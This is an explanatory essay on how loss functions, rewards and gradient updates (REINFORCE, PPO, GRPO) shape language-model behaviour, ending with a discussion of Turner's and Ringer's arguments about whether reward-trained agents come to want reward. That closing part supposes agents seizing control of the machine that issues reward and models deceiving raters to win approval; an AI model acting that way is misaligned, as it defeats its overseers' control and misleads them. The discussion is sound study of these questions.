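# Explaining a neural network's behaviour by its training objective: reward functions, loss functions and gradient updates

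## Loss, reward, weight update and trained model

The training objective of a neural network is the quantity that engineers choose for training to raise or lower. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the objective is at first accuracy in predicting text, and later usually a score that people or programs give to the model's answers. Many everyday explanations of what such models do just name the objective. People say that a chatbot flatters its users because training rewarded approval, or that it gets a date wrong because it only predicts the next word. Such explanations can be right, and researchers give them too. But they use a scoring rule that engineers apply during training to explain the behaviour of a network that answers a user months later, when nobody is applying the rule. To judge them, a reader needs to know what the loss, reward, weight update and trained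 model are, and when each is involved.

### The network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Text enters the calculation as tokens, short strings of characters that each have a numerical identifier. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each identifier into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes something about the token, and changes the vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage. These intermediate values are called activations. They depend on the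 input, so they vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same.

A forward pass is one run of the network's calculation from input to output. In a language model, it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. Researchers call the network a policy when they consider only how it maps inputs to probabilities of actions or tokens. The mechanism of a behaviour is the computation in the weights and activations that produces it.

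### How training changes it

A network's weights start out random, so its output is noise. Training then applies a very large number of gradient updates. Each update uses calculus to find the direction that locally improves the objective on the current data, then changes all the weights slightly in that direction. The stages of training differ mainly in where the objective's score comes from.

Pre-training uses a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from a target. The target is the next token in a document, and the loss is high when the network gave that token a low probability. Nobody has to label the text, so engineers can use enormous amounts of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but the model trains on example conversations that show the sort of answer its developers want.

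Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model produces its own answer, and a grader gives that answer a number, called the reward. The grader can be a human rater, a test suite that runs code the model wrote, another language model, or a reward model, which is a second network that engineers train to imitate human ratings. The reward function is the rule that turns an output into a number. The term *objective* covers both a loss, which training lowers, and an expected reward, which training raises.

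The LessWrong essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a training loop in which the model acts through a batch of episodes and a reward function scores the actions in each one. Gradient descent then changes the parameters to make the good actions more likely, and the bad ones less likely, in the next batch. Researchers use "reinforcement" to mean an update that makes a sampled output more probable. The term, borrowed from animal psychology, refers here only to the change in probability and does not imply that the model experiences reward.

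### What still runs when a user types a prompt

To deploy a model, a company copies the trained weights onto its servers. The software converts each prompt into tokens and runs repeated forward passes to produce an answer. It does not compare the answer with a target or update the weights afterwards.

| Part | During training | When a user types a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | change a little at every update | fixed |
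| Forward pass and activations | run on training text or on the model's own attempts | run on the user's prompt |
| Loss function and target text | score predictions in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning | absent |
| Grader and reward function | score the model's answers in reinforcement learning | normally absent |
| Gradient update | follows the scoring | absent |

A deployed model normally answers without any reward being computed, but developers can arrange otherwise. A reward model can run alongside the deployed model and pick the best of several drafts. A reader's comment under *Models Don't "Get Reward"* adds that one could feed the reward value to the model itself, though common reinforcement learning does not. A company may also collect conversations and train on them later, which changes the next version of the model but not the answers already given. Outside such arrangements,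 the objective affects an answer only through the weights it helped to produce. Those weights may hold information about training, including what graders liked, just as they hold information about geography. Whether a given model has such information and acts on it has to be investigated for that model.

### One habit, four questions

Suppose an assistant apologises too often. A user asks how many grams there are in two cups of flour, gets a correct figure and asks whether the assistant is sure. The assistant apologises for the confusion and repeats the figure. Why does it apologise?

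Biologists have had trouble with "why" for a long time. Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, pointed out that the word may mean "how come?" or "what for?". His example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire that set off south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes, all of them legitimate:

- The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter.
- Its species has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli; the screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution and stays.
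- The shortening days had made its body ready to migrate.
- A cold air mass passed over on the 25th.

Mayr called the day length and the cold air, acting on the bird's body, the proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition ultimate causes, meaning causes that natural selection has built into the animal over many thousands of generations. He thought a complete understanding needs both, and that many of biologists' heated arguments had been wasted because one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate one. He borrowed an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, but a very young tadpole fed thyroid gland grows legs at once, long before it could live on land. The experiment shows what triggers the growth, but it does not refute the explanation of why frogs have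 legs.

Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division. In *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963), he asked what mechanism causes a behaviour, how it develops over the animal's life, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. According to Taborsky (2014), three of these questions came from Julian Huxley, and Tinbergen added the one about development. Tinbergen wanted biologists to keep the questions distinct and give each equal attention. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues applied the four questions to machines in *Machine Behaviour* (2019), and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reworded them for research on the internals of AI systems. In that wording, "development" covers the engineering methods that give a machine its behaviour, such as training data and architecture, and "evolution" covers the incentives that shaped the dominant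 models in AI.

For a single habit of a single model the list needs some changes. Evolution in the sense just given is a matter of industry history and can drop out. Function narrows to what the habit did for the score during training. And a question about aims has to come in, because talk about AI slips so easily from what training favoured to what the model is after. Mayr's essay already keeps these apart. A migrating bird acts purposefully, he wrote, because it has a program that makes it do so, while natural selection, which produced the program, has no purpose at all. Asking why the assistant apologises can therefore mean any of the following:

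1. What in training brought the habit about?
2. What did the habit achieve there?
3. What computation produces it now?
4. Does the model aim at anything by it?

An assistant's habit of apologising may have several causes in its training. The pre-training text may contain thousands of exchanges in which an apology follows a complaint. The people who wrote the fine-tuning examples may have opened many of them with "sorry", or the raters in reinforcement learning may have preferred contrite answers. Each explanation implies that the assistant would apologise less if the engineers had left out those exchanges or examples, or used other raters. More than one explanation may be true.

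Updates may have strengthened a model's habit of apologising because replies to annoyed users got higher ratings when they began with an apology. But the apology may have had no effect on the ratings. Suppose the raters liked replies that corrected a mistake, and the model's corrections nearly always came with an apology. In the common set-up a whole answer gets one score, so an update that makes the correction more probable also makes the apology more probable. If the two rarely occur apart, nothing in the scores separates them. The raters' preference for corrections is then part of how the habit formed, even though the apology itself never raised a score.

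*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the component parts, their causal interactions, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. Several mechanisms could produce the assistant's apology in the flour conversation. One part of the network might detect that the user doubts the last answer, and a later part might then make "sorry" more probable. The network might instead react to any short question that follows a finished answer, or apologetic openings might have become more probable in every context. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by trying a cheerful follow-up question, or by suppressing the suspected part and checking whether the apology disappears. Suppressing the part is the counterpart of feeding thyroid to the tadpole, and knowing the raters' taste does not replace that test.

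A model aims at something by apologising if it represents some outcome, such as a calmer user, and apologises because it represents the apology as a way to get there. This can be tested in a conversation where the user says that apologies annoy him. A model that aims to calm him should stop apologising and try something else, while a model with a mere reflex would apologise for the annoyance. A model might also aim at a high rating, but it is disputed whether models trained on reward come to aim at reward. Even if apologising consistently raised the score in training, that doesn't establish what the model aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

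### How far the objective answers them

So the objective can be part of the cause of a behaviour without directly producing it. When the assistant apologises about the flour, the model's weights and the activations they produce on that prompt generate the apology. The objective helps explain what in training caused the habit and what the habit achieved there. It doesn't show what computation is running now or whether the model aims at anything.

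Even an account of a model's training history is incomplete if it names only the objective. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but that alone gives no clear way to explain why the first is good on who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. Likewise, in the apology case, two assistants may share the objective of "human approval" while only one has the habit, because their raters or fine-tuning examples differed.

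The comparison with biology has some formal support. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a simple model of reinforcement learning in which a system picks responses at random and a successful response gains weight in proportion to its success. If the weights are read as shares of a population and the payoffs as fitness, the same model describes natural selection. The comparison is weaker for a language model, because training updates a single set of weights rather than a population of competitors that reproduce. Another difference is that engineers choose the objective for a purpose. The question "What for?" can therefore be answered correctly about the company, which wanted polite software, without being answered about the model.

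Biologists have also criticised Mayr's division itself. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) accept that it suits bird migration, because the birds don't affect the seasons. It suits the peacock's tail less well. Peahens' preferences select for the tail and evolve along with it, so a proximate cause of mating today is also a source of selection. Reinforcement learning has a similar feedback loop. The grader can only score answers that the current policy produces, so the policy's mechanism one week helps determine what the next week's updates strengthen. If an assistant always includes the apology, raters can't prefer an answer without one. Once a model is deployed with fixed weights, its answers no longer affect its mechanism, and the division applies without this problem.

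For many purposes, the objective is still the most compact explanation available. People wrote it down explicitly, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that one can reason from this well-understood part to behaviour that is much less well understood. They use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which places the objective at the level concerned with what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The procedure the network uses to approximate that solution, and the way its units and weights carry out the procedure, belong to two other levels with their own methods.

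## How a loss or a reward changes the weights

For each gradient update, the training software computes a derivative for every weight, which measures how fast the objective would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly. Together, these derivatives form the gradient. The update changes each weight in proportion to its derivative, in the direction that reduces a loss or increases an expected reward, and a number called the learning rate scales the change. Understanding what an objective does to a network therefore requires looking at what goes into those derivatives.

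### From a wrong prediction to every weight

The last layer of a language model produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is t, then

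L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now take the derivative with respect to one logit, zᵢ. The first term contributes −1 if i is the target token and 0 if it isn't. The second term contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ again. The result is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The gradient at the logits is the predicted probability minus the target.

If a vocabulary has three tokens, "grams", "ounces" and "cups", with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the text continues with "ounces", the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are +0.665, −0.755 and +0.090. Training lowers the loss, so the update moves each logit in the opposite direction to the sign of its derivative. The logit of "ounces" goes up and the other two go down, "grams" by more because the network had given it more probability.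 If one could subtract the derivatives directly from the logits, "ounces" would rise to 55% and "grams" would fall to 36%.

Nobody can adjust the logits directly, though, because the network calculates them afresh for every input. The update has to reach them through the weights. Suppose the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations hₖ, so that zᵢ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ hₖ. By the chain rule, the derivative for a single weight is

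∂L/∂Wᵢₖ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) × hₖ

The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the error at the weight's output end multiplied by the activation at its input end. If a weight connects an activation of 2 to the logit of "ounces", where the error is −0.755, its derivative is −0.755 × 2 = −1.51. If the activation is 0, the derivative is 0, so this example doesn't change the weight.

The same rule carries the error one layer further back. Each activation hₖ feeds into all the logits, so the loss responds to it through all of them:

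∂L/∂hₖ = Σᵢ Wᵢₖ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

If hₖ is itself a function f of a weighted sum of earlier activations, the software multiplies this error by the slope of f, and then by each earlier activation, to get the derivatives for the weights in that layer. It repeats this down to the first layer, a procedure called backpropagation. The attention layers of a language model have longer formulas, but the chain rule applies to them in the same way.

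The errors propagate back through the current weights, which appear in the last formula as Wᵢₖ. Two networks can therefore receive the same sentence, make the same prediction and have the same loss, but still get different updates. The loss determines only the error at the logits, which is then spread over millions or billions of weights in a way that depends on the current network.

### Replacing the target with a reward

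In reinforcement learning, the objective is the expected reward: the average score of the answers that the policy would give. For a prompt x, with π(y | x) as the probability of answer y and R(y) as its reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. The weights influence J only through the probabilities, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights. Nobody can add this up directly, since there are far too many possible answers. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

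∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The software can estimate an average by sampling. It has the model write some answers, gets a reward for each, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and takes the mean. This is the REINFORCE method, which Williams published in 1992. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* expands the acronym as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇log π.

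An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. If the model also calls tools or acts in a simulated world, the responses it gets affect which episodes occur. But, as Lambert notes in his derivation, the probabilities of those responses given the model's actions don't depend on the weights, so their terms drop out of the gradient.

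At the logits, the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability is yᵢ − pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the token the model sampled and 0 for the others. This is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed, because training increases a log-probability but decreases a loss. A REINFORCE update is therefore a supervised update with the model's own answer as the target text, scaled by the reward. A reward of 2 makes the step twice as large as a reward of 1, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

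So the reward is a coefficient in the update, not an input to the policy. The policy generates the answer from the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the grader scores it afterwards. Two graders that return 0.7 for the same answer cause the same update, even if one is a person and the other is a script that counts words. The calculation never differentiates the reward, so the grader can be a person or any program.

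Some versions of reinforcement learning train a network to predict reward. PPO, described below, uses a second network, called a value function or critic, to estimate from the text so far how much reward will follow. In language-model training, this is usually a separate copy of the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) also allows the policy and the value function to share weights. The combined loss then trains the shared weights partly to predict reward, so one would expect them to contain information about it. Even with shared weights, the reward for an answer is not an input to the forward pass that produces that answer.

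### Answers the model never gives

The REINFORCE formula averages over answers sampled from the policy. An answer that is never sampled gets no reward, so no update reinforces it directly.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites cross-entropy, the supervised loss, as a REINFORCE gradient for an episode of one token. The target token gets a reward of 1/p, where p is the model's current probability for it, and all other tokens get 0. A target at 24.5% would get about 4, and a target at 0.1% would get 1,000. The larger reward exactly compensates for how rarely the model would produce the token. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such correction. If a good answer has probability p and gets a reward of 1, while every alternative gets 0, the expected push on the good answer's logit is p(1 − p). Supervised training on that answer gives a push of 1 − p, which is a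 thousand times stronger for an answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts.

In practice, sampling makes the effect of a reward uneven. If a model makes 64 attempts at a question, an answer with probability 0.1% has only about a 6% chance of appearing at least once. If it doesn't appear, the updates contain no information about it.

The word "directly" is needed in that claim because the probability of an unsampled answer can still change. In the example with three tokens, if the model produces "grams" and receives a reward of −1, the update lowers the logit of "grams" by 0.335 and raises those of "ounces" and "cups" by 0.245 and 0.090. The model produced neither of these two, and nobody judged either to be better. They gain because probabilities must sum to one, and "ounces" gains more because it was already more likely than "cups". The probability of an unsampled answer can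 also change because it depends on weights that other answers use, as a later example in this section shows.

### Reward and punishment have no fixed zero

Suppose an engineer adds the same number b to every reward. The expected gradient acquires an extra term:

E[b ∇log π] = b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, and the derivative of a constant is 0. Adding b therefore doesn't change the expected gradient.

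Suppose the apologising assistant apologises with probability 10% in some situation, and its decision depends on a single logit. The derivative of the log-probability of its reply with respect to that logit is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it apologises and −0.1 if it doesn't. The table gives the push on the logit (reward times derivative) under four scoring schemes. In each scheme, an apology earns 1 more than no apology.

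| Reward with apology / without | Push after an apology (10% of replies) | Push after no apology (90% of replies) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| 101 / 100 | +90.9 | −10 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 / −0.1 | +0.81 | +0.01 | +0.09 |

In the second scheme no answer ever gets a positive score, yet the habit grows at the same average rate as in the first. In the third, every answer scores at least 100. The expected update depends only on differences between the scores of answers the model might have given, so zero does not separate reward from punishment, as those words suggest it should. Saying that training punished a model for apologising means that apologies scored lower than its other replies.

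The schemes do differ in noise. Individual pushes in the third range from −10 to +90.9 around an average of 0.09, so a small batch may easily move the logit the wrong way. Engineers therefore subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from each reward. The fourth scheme is the first with a baseline of 0.1, its average reward. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer did than expected in that situation. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so engineers can choose it purely to reduce noise.

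The invariance holds for a constant added to the score of each whole answer. A bonus of 0.01 per token breaks it, because a longer answer has a larger total bonus, which changes the differences between scores.

### PPO and clipping

Generating answers is expensive, so engineers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, however, the policy has changed and the batch no longer represents what it would produce. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced for this problem. For each token it tracks the ratio r between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Training then raises the average of

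min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds r within the given bounds. A typical ε is 0.2.

At the first step on a batch, r equals 1 and the formula has the same gradient as REINFORCE with a baseline. On later steps, if A is positive, the objective rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so its gradient there is zero. A token whose probability started at 10% therefore gets no further push from this batch once it reaches 12%. If A is negative, the push stops once the probability has fallen to 8%. The clipping doesn't apply to a token that has moved in the wrong direction, so a token with positive A that has dropped below 8% still gets pushed back up.

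The formula doesn't strictly limit how far a probability can move, because updates for other tokens change the same weights and can carry the ratio past the boundary. But clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2. With no clipping or other restraint it was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

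Clipping also means that the reward function alone doesn't determine what training reinforces. A token with a probability of 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Lambert points out that a rare but important token, such as a key step in a line of reasoning, can hit this limit and lose its gradient before the model has learned to produce it reliably.

In language-model training, the number that multiplies the gradient often depends on more than the grader's score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, describes a standard penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token. This lowers the reward for any token that the current policy makes much more probable than the reference model did, even when the grader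 gives the answer a high score.

### GRPO and the comparison within a group

PPO's value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it costly to train. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

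Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The rest of the formula, including the clipping, is close to PPO's. In the paper's main experiment the group had 64 answers, and the training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong answer has −2.65. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 in all three cases, but its advantage varies by a factor of seven.

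GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves each individual update unchanged, not just the average update, because the mean rises by the same amount. Doubling every reward also has no effect, because the standard deviation doubles too.

If all eight answers get the same score, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The group then contributes no reward gradient, whether the answers were all wrong or all perfect. Likewise, an apology that opens every reply in a group gives none of them an advantage over the others.

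A group of answers with equal scores can still contribute to an update. GRPO adds the penalty for drifting from the reference model to the loss as a separate term, which can change the weights even when the advantages are all 0. According to Lambert, many teams that train models on reasoning problems now leave the penalty out. Without it, a group with equal scores has no effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO to train on mathematics, states that every group must contain at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer.

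In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this as a formal property of the method. A false step in an answer that reaches the right result therefore also becomes more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tries an alternative called process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for the current and later steps, so tokens in different parts of an answer can get different advantages.

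The way the loss is averaged also affects the update. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length before averaging over the group. Lambert works through an example with two answers of four and seven tokens and equal advantages. Each token of the short answer gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token of the long one gets 0.14. If both answers were wrong, the update would therefore discourage each token of the long answer less. Other versions divide by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a fixed maximum length, and both remove the difference in his example. Two companies using identical graders and prompts could push their models towards answers of different lengths just by averaging the loss differently.

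### How a habit spreads beyond the rewarded context

All these formulas describe what happens to answers the model gave to training prompts. Training also affects answers to other prompts, through the weights they share with the training prompts. A model with three weights is enough to show this.

Suppose an assistant talks to novices (N) and experts (E), and the logit for apologising in context c is z = u + v_c. The weight u affects both contexts, while v_N affects only conversations with novices and v_E only those with experts. At the start, u = −2.197 and both v weights are 0. Since the assistant has only two options, to apologise or not, softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the probability of an apology is 10% in both contexts.

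Now train on conversations with novices only, where an apology earns 1 more than no apology. The expected gradient for the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The logit is a plain sum, so u and v_N each have this derivative too. The derivative for v_E is 0, because v_E played no part in any training conversation. A step of size 10 adds 0.9 to u and 0.9 to v_N:

- With novices, the logit becomes −2.197 + 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.397, a probability of about 40%.
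- With experts, it becomes −2.197 + 0.9 = −1.297, a probability of about 21%.

The habit has doubled with experts even though no expert conversation was part of the training and no grader ever scored an apology to an expert. A second step of the same size takes it to about 99% with novices and 75% with experts. (Real steps are far smaller. The learning rate in *DeepSeekMath* was one millionth, and training takes many steps.)

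How far the habit spreads between contexts depends on which weights they share. If the shared weight u had been replaced with a fixed −2.197, the first step would have raised the habit to 21% with novices and left it at 10% with experts. With u alone, the habit would have risen together in both contexts. The reward function is the same in these two cases as in the original network. Predicting the spread would therefore require knowing which weights the contexts share, and nobody can simply read that off a large language model.

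The rewards for apologising to novices, together with the shared weight, caused the network to apologise to experts as well. It would be false to explain this by saying "Training rewarded it for apologising to experts". Engineers who want the network to apologise only to novices would need some training conversations with experts in which apologies score lower.

### The weights that change need not be the ones that acted

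The common description of reinforcement as strengthening whatever produced the rewarded output matches the formulas only roughly. We can again see why in a very small model.

Suppose an output has the logit a·x₁ + b·x₂, with weights a = 0 and b = 1 and inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1. The logit is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, which gives the output a probability of 73%. All of the logit comes from b, so deleting a would not have changed theout­put.

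Suppose the model produces this output and receives a reward of 1. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Multiplying this by x₁ gives the derivative for a, and multiplying it by x₂ gives the derivative for b. Both inputs are 1, so both derivatives are 0.27. With a step size of 1, a becomes 0.27 and b becomes 1.27. The output's probability on this input rises to 82%, and half of the increase in the logit comes from a, which was 0 before the update.

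On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the update raises the probability from 50% (a logit of 0) to 57%. The reward has started a second route to the same output, which works even when the input used by the first route is missing.

A derivative measures how much the output would change if the weight changed, not how much the weight contributed to the output. A weight that worked against the output can still be updated to favour it. For example, if a had been −0.5, its derivative would still have been positive.

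The common description is still partly right. If x₁ had been 0, the weight a would have received no update. In a deeper network, a weight gets no gradient from an example if its input activation is 0, or if it feeds a unit whose output has no influence on anything later in the network. Reinforcement therefore concentrates on the parts of the network that were active and connected to the output when the model gave its answer. Within those parts, it also strengthens weights that didn't help produce the answer but could have.

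## Whether being trained on reward means wanting reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the view that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward itself, if necessary by taking control of the machine that issues it. Many people have reached that view because reinforcement learning is described in terms that seem to give the learner an aim. A standard textbook, for example, describes it as learning to "map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner makes an argument about what follows from the way training works and a prediction about what trained agents will value, and the argument could be right even if the prediction turns out wrong.

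### From the update to the goal

Turner's argument runs in four steps:

1. Reward acts on a policy through the weight update.
2. The update strengthens what contributed to the rewarded actions.
3. What contributed need not include any representation of reward.
4. So training on reward does not, by definition, make reward the policy's goal.

Turner imagines a robot and a person who presses a button whenever the robot drops trash into a can. Each press triggers an update to the robot's network. While the robot was working, the network was detecting an object and computing the movements to pick it up, so the update makes those responses to trash more likely. The network can do all this without representing the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the agent receives and would like more of. With that replacement,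 "the robot wants reward" becomes "the robot wants its cognition updated", which plainly needs evidence.

If the robot later learns that button presses cause updates, it can predict that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again. Knowing this does not in itself give the robot a motive to press the button, and the past updates strengthened its responses to trash.

Turner describes how someone could come to want reward. A person who goes out for pizza usually has thoughts such as "the shop is nearby" and "lift the slice". Another person might go because they think the pizza will be very rewarding. If the pizza then triggers learning in the brain, that learning strengthens the habit of acting on thoughts about reward. Turner argues only that this doesn't have to happen.

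The second step in the original essay was that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general account of policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The two-weight network in the previous section shows why, since a weight that had contributed nothing to the output increased as much as the weight that produced it. The conclusion still holds, because strengthening an unused weight doesn't require a representation of reward either. But the correction matters for Turner's prediction, because updates can start new routes to an action as well as strengthen old ones.

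Turner also denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is. Many practitioners read a reward of 1 for tidying up trash as the value of tidiness, whereas he reads it as part of a schedule for shaping the network. The update rule partly supports him, since only the differences between scores affect the expected update. Still, engineers give higher scores to the answers they prefer, so the scores can express the engineers' preferences without describing the policy's.

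### Pizza without reward, reward without pizza

Turner clarifies what he is arguing against by defining a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is a choice between receiving reward without eating pizza and eating pizza without receiving reward.

In the robot's training, putting trash in the can always brings a button press, so a robot that pursues tidiness and one that pursues presses behave alike. A high training score is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other. To tell the two robots apart, someone has to let the robot fill the can with the button disconnected, or give it a working button with no trash in reach.

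In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave no pleasure. He concludes that people are weakly motivated by their own experience, though he doesn't equate pleasure with reward in the brain. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake.

The definition concerns only choices, and Turner says that a system can meet it without explicitly representing reward. For example, a robot with a fixed habit of pressing buttons might meet it. Showing that the robot presses because it expects reward requires a further experiment, such as letting it learn that someone has cut the wire. It should then stop pressing if it was aiming at reward, but would continue if it was acting from habit.

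### Why Turner expected agents to value something else

Turner predicted that reward would be at most a secondary value for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). He rejects the common argument that training produces agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, he answers, but it produced people who care about friends, food and sex, and very few who care about the number of their genes in the next generation. This example shows that being selected for something doesn't imply wanting it, but it can't show that artificial agents will turn out as people did.

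He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He argues that people who expect thoughts about reward to become established early in training should explain why they don't expect the same of thoughts about a blue wall that happens to be in the room.

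Some theorems seem to promise more than this. Value iteration, a classical method, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount for delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away adds about 349 to the value of the present state. If that exceeds the value of anything nearby, the agent heads for the distant reward. Turner points out that an agent guaranteed to behave this way would cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But the guarantee requires the method to take every state and action into account, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. Learning therefore need not end in reward-seeking, though this argument doesn't establish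 what an agent with limited experience will learn instead.

Turner's last reason concerns agents that can foresee their own training. Suppose a robot already values tidy rooms and understands that pressing its own button would train it to keep pressing. Rooms would then be less tidy, so the robot leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning works for most goals, and that it explains why people who know about addictive drugs usually avoid them. The argument works only if the agent acquires such a goal, and enough foresight, before it starts to seek reward.

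### Breeding many dogs or changing one

Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, published later in 2022, uses dogs to restate part of Turner's argument. Ringer recommends thinking of reward as selection rather than incentive. People usually picture a trainer giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, and the dog sitting because it wants biscuits. He thinks reinforcement learning is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest. The trainer eventually has a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

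Ringer applies this to the worry that training on human approval will make models deceptive. The usual explanation is that models want approval and learn that deception gets it, but Ringer separates two possibilities. Raters may approve of deceptive answers that they would reject if they knew more, and updates then make such answers more likely. Or training may produce a model that pursues some internal goal closely correlated with approval, and that model may deceive people to achieve it. The distinction is useful because only the second possibility requires a claim about what the model wants.

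But Ringer goes further and calls it obvious that no learned goal will be "get more reward", since the model never receives the reward as an input. This doesn't follow, because a model could represent a future score and act to raise it without ever receiving it, just as people buy life insurance for the sake of a payment they will never see.

The breeding comparison also misdescribes gradient descent. A breeder picks among dogs that already differ, and doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting. Gradient descent changes a single network, using a derivative for every weight. The process involves some selection among answers, because the model writes several and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. But the update does this by modifying the network itself, much as if a trainer operated on one dog's brain after every attempt.

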